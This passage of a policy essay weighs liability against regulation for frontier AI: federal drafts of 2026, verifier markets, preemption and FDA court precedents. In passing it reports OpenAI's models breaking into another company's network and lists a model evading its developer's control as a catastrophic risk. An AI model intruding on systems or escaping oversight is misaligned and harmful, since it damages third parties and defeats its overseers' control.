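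A legislature can set rules that change slowly, such as a duty to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons before anyone uses it, but it is badly suited to revising test methods every few months. Under a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls this indefensible because Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI systems might be fully improving themselves by 2027.

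A standards body can move faster and employ specialists. In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state responded with boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers later wrote a model code that many states adopted and engineers still revise. But the code became binding only because governments adopted it, and inspectors had to check the boilers. A legislature that adopts all future versions in advance gives a private body the power to make law, which some state courts do not allow. Using the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would avoid that problem.

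Private companies could also supervise developers. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed that governments set the safety results they want and license companies to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these companies, which could develop better tests to win customers. The government could withdraw the licence of any company that let dangerous models through.

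Congress has considered something similar. Under *The Great American AI Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, licensed verifiers would audit a developer's compliance and judge whether its safety framework was adequate. Judging the framework matters because a developer can easily comply with a weak one. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), in July.

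Developers may choose the most lenient verifier. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

Good evidence for this worry comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was often higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

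AI tests are harder to repeat than chimney measurements, but the same remedies could work. They would require a supervisor to assign the verifiers, hold the money and repeat some of the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with about five laboratories to examine, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. It also warns that a requirement for government assessment would be only as strong as the government's testing centre, which would need enough staff to keep up with every frontier release.

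A rule also works only if someone notices when a developer breaks it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), observes that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with SB 53 and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) therefore proposes both government examiners and binding federal standards that the government would revise periodically.

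A legislature can therefore divide the work among several bodies and keep the supervisor small. But if nobody updates the requirement or checks compliance, the required assessment will gradually become obsolete, and developers will still be liable for skipping it.

### Liability at the centre

Weil would make liability the main tool and use other policies to fill the gaps. Economists often recommend a tax when companies harm others without paying for it, and a carbon tax is feasible because governments can measure emissions. The risk from an AI developer's decisions is harder to measure, but the harm may be easier to trace to a particular system than climate damage is to a particular power plant. Weil would therefore hold developers liable for the harm instead of taxing the risk.

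Weil also thinks supervisors are good at enforcing established safety practices but bad at making companies discover new ones. New practices are needed because nobody yet knows how to make extremely capable AI reliably safe. A developer that only has to follow rules can stop once it has followed them, but one that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for better methods. Weil therefore prefers strict liability to negligence, which mostly rewards developers for doing what is already standard.

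Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage useful innovation, because developers do not receive all the benefits of their models. Weil replies that governments can pay for those benefits through grants, prizes and tax credits. Letting developers impose risks on strangers is a clumsy way to subsidize innovation, since it helps the most dangerous projects most. This is a good reply if a legislature provides the subsidies.

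Even Weil leaves considerable room for direct rules. Some harms, such as political disinformation, would never produce a successful claim. A developer may be unable to protect its model weights from a foreign government's hackers, no matter how large its liability, so Weil would consider security rules and government help. Weil also suggests some direct regulation of openly released models, and compulsory insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities.

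### Liability in a supporting role

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung took the opposite view in 2024, writing that they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They argued that tort law could fill part of the gap until Congress created a supervisor, and would still be useful afterwards. Courts can judge an accident that no rule covers. A company also finds it harder to influence many courts in many states than to win over one agency. The prospect of damages gives developers an extra reason to obey rules when a supervisor cannot easily check compliance.

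By 2026 Ramakrishnan regarded supervision as urgent. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* still defends negligence liability. Better liability rules can reduce the weaknesses of that approach, such as insolvency, the shortage of neutral experts and the incentive not to test, but not eliminate them. Independent checks before release address these weaknesses more directly.

A supervisor can also misuse its power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked a rarely used authority against Anthropic. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators called the administration's approach to model access "ad hoc and unpredictable", but they also wrote that the government could not be passive after OpenAI's models broke into another company's network. Their complaint supports setting clear limits on a supervisor more than it supports having no supervisor.

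Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree mainly about how much a legislature can improve liability law. If juries could estimate catastrophic risk reasonably well and small accidents usually came before large ones, Weil's system could deter much of the danger. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the case for requiring a cheap, useful test doesn't depend on either.

### Critics of broad liability

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects to giving courts so much influence over a general-purpose technology. He argues that judges and juries would make the rules piecemeal, after accidents, and that developers could not predict them. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over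 their customers' misuse of models.

In the hospital case, this would leave the patient without a tort claim against a certified developer, because a criminal misused the model. That is a serious loss for her unless certification makes such attacks much less likely. The arrangement might still be good for the public if tort law deters developers as weakly as its critics think, but then developers who don't much fear lawsuits would have little reason to volunteer for certification.

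Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law is more concerned about the number of lawmakers. In *1,000 AI Bills* (2025), he and Adam Thierer urged Congress to preempt conflicting state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules would burden innovation, especially at small companies. Tort law also varies by state, so the same concern applies. The concern is weaker for a rule that covers only a handful of very large developers, and Congress could remove most of the variation by enacting a national liability rule.

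### What the federal drafts would do about a missing assessment

The federal proposals of 2026 differ sharply in what would happen to a developer that omitted an assessment.

| Proposal | Who would check the model | Consequence of a missing assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | In dispute | Possibly a blocked release, which the developer could challenge in court | Under negotiation in autumn 2026, with no published text in September |
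| Cantwell's framework | Government and outside testers, with independent audits | No release until an audit; civil or criminal penalties possible | Principles without bill text |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | The omission alone would not justify blocking the model | Anthropic has promised revisions |

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have led talks on a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026) in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government could also block unsafe models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. A developer that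 had skipped its assessment would have little proof to provide. But someone would have to demand that proof, and a general duty of care does not specify which tests count as reasonable.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators disagreed mainly about who should run the safety tests. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the bill to face a difficult path, although it was then the most likely route to a law in 2026.

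In October, Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a separate framework that deals most directly with a missing assessment. Under the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write and regularly update the standards, and developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Cantwell has left enforcement to later negotiations. If the eventual bill gave someone the power to stop a release, a developer could not simply pay a fine and carry on.

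Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act on the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The two proposals would combine a check before release with a better chance of compensation afterwards.

Anthropic's position changed between June and October. Quartz (2026) reported that its June framework called for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the later draft bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

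Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department would then need to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also complains that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, while the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

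Even in Case B, where the expected harm without the assessment is $500 million, a court might well decide that a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack is not "imminent". A developer that skipped the evaluation would also deprive the department of some of its best evidence. Such a law would need a substantial penalty for the omission itself.

Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security, escapes from containment and the automation of AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its intended task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026).

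A 2025 bill by senators Hawley and Blumenthal is simpler and stricter. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would make deployment conditional on compliance and impose steep daily fines. A daily fine suits a missing assessment because the total grows until the developer completes one. At $1 million a day, the total would exceed the assessment's $100 million cost after 100 days.

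None of these proposals has become law, and bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won both houses in November, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Their win makes it more likely that Cantwell will chair the Commerce Committee and have a chance to turn the framework into a bill.

### What preemption would remove

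Federal law can displace state law through an express clause in a statute or by implication where the two conflict. The Senate draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a temporary version in the June House draft. Anthropic's draft would displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

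If Congress preempted those statutes, the hospital patient might still be able to sue for negligence, but she could no longer rely on a state duty to assess the model. Unless Congress created a federal duty, she would have to persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have run the test.

Whether someone harmed by an AI model can sue may depend on a few words in a federal statute. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman fell overboard and was killed by the boat's propeller. Her husband argued that the motor should have had a propeller guard. A federal statute barred states from enforcing their own boat safety "law or regulation", but the Supreme Court held that these words did not cover ordinary tort claims, partly because the statute expressly preserved them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that a ban on state "requirements" that differed from federal ones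 did cover tort claims. Congress should therefore state plainly whether victims of AI models can still sue.

### Whether official approval should bar lawsuits

*Riegel* concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery during heart treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after its most demanding review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per application. The Court ruled that the patient could not use state tort law to argue that the approved design or label was unsafe. The Court reasoned that a jury sees the patient a device has injured but not the patients it has helped.

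*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) reached the opposite result for a drug. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic's injection of an anti-nausea drug entered an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the Court allowed her claim that the warning was too weak. The statute did not expressly bar such claims, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. The Court also noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor some 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers knew more about their own products than the agency did.

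Frontier AI is more like the drug in *Wyeth*. A developer keeps learning about its model after release and can usually change the safeguards on its own service within hours. Government reviewers of AI would have far less experience than the FDA's. If approval ended liability, the developer would have less reason to act on a danger that appeared later.

Even a rule like the one in *Riegel* would not necessarily protect a developer that skipped the assessment, because it might have no approval to rely on. *Riegel* also left room for state claims that match a federal duty, so the patient could argue that the developer broke the federal rule and that state law gives her damages. She would have a harder case if the developer obtained approval with a misleading report. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Court held that people with allegedly faulty bone screws could not bring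 state claims over fraud on the FDA during the approval process.

Van der Merwe and colleagues are cautious about any liability shield, even for developers that comply with every rule. A shield reduces the reward for doing more than the rules require, so safety practices could stop improving while the field is still young. Without a shield, a developer can still use its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and a jury can consider dangers that the supervisor missed.

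A legislature that wants to give developers more credit for a supervisor's approval could shield them from punitive damages only. New Jersey does this for makers of FDA-approved drugs, unless the company knowingly withheld or misrepresented important information. An AI statute could apply the same rule to the model version that the supervisor examined. Injured people could still recover their losses.
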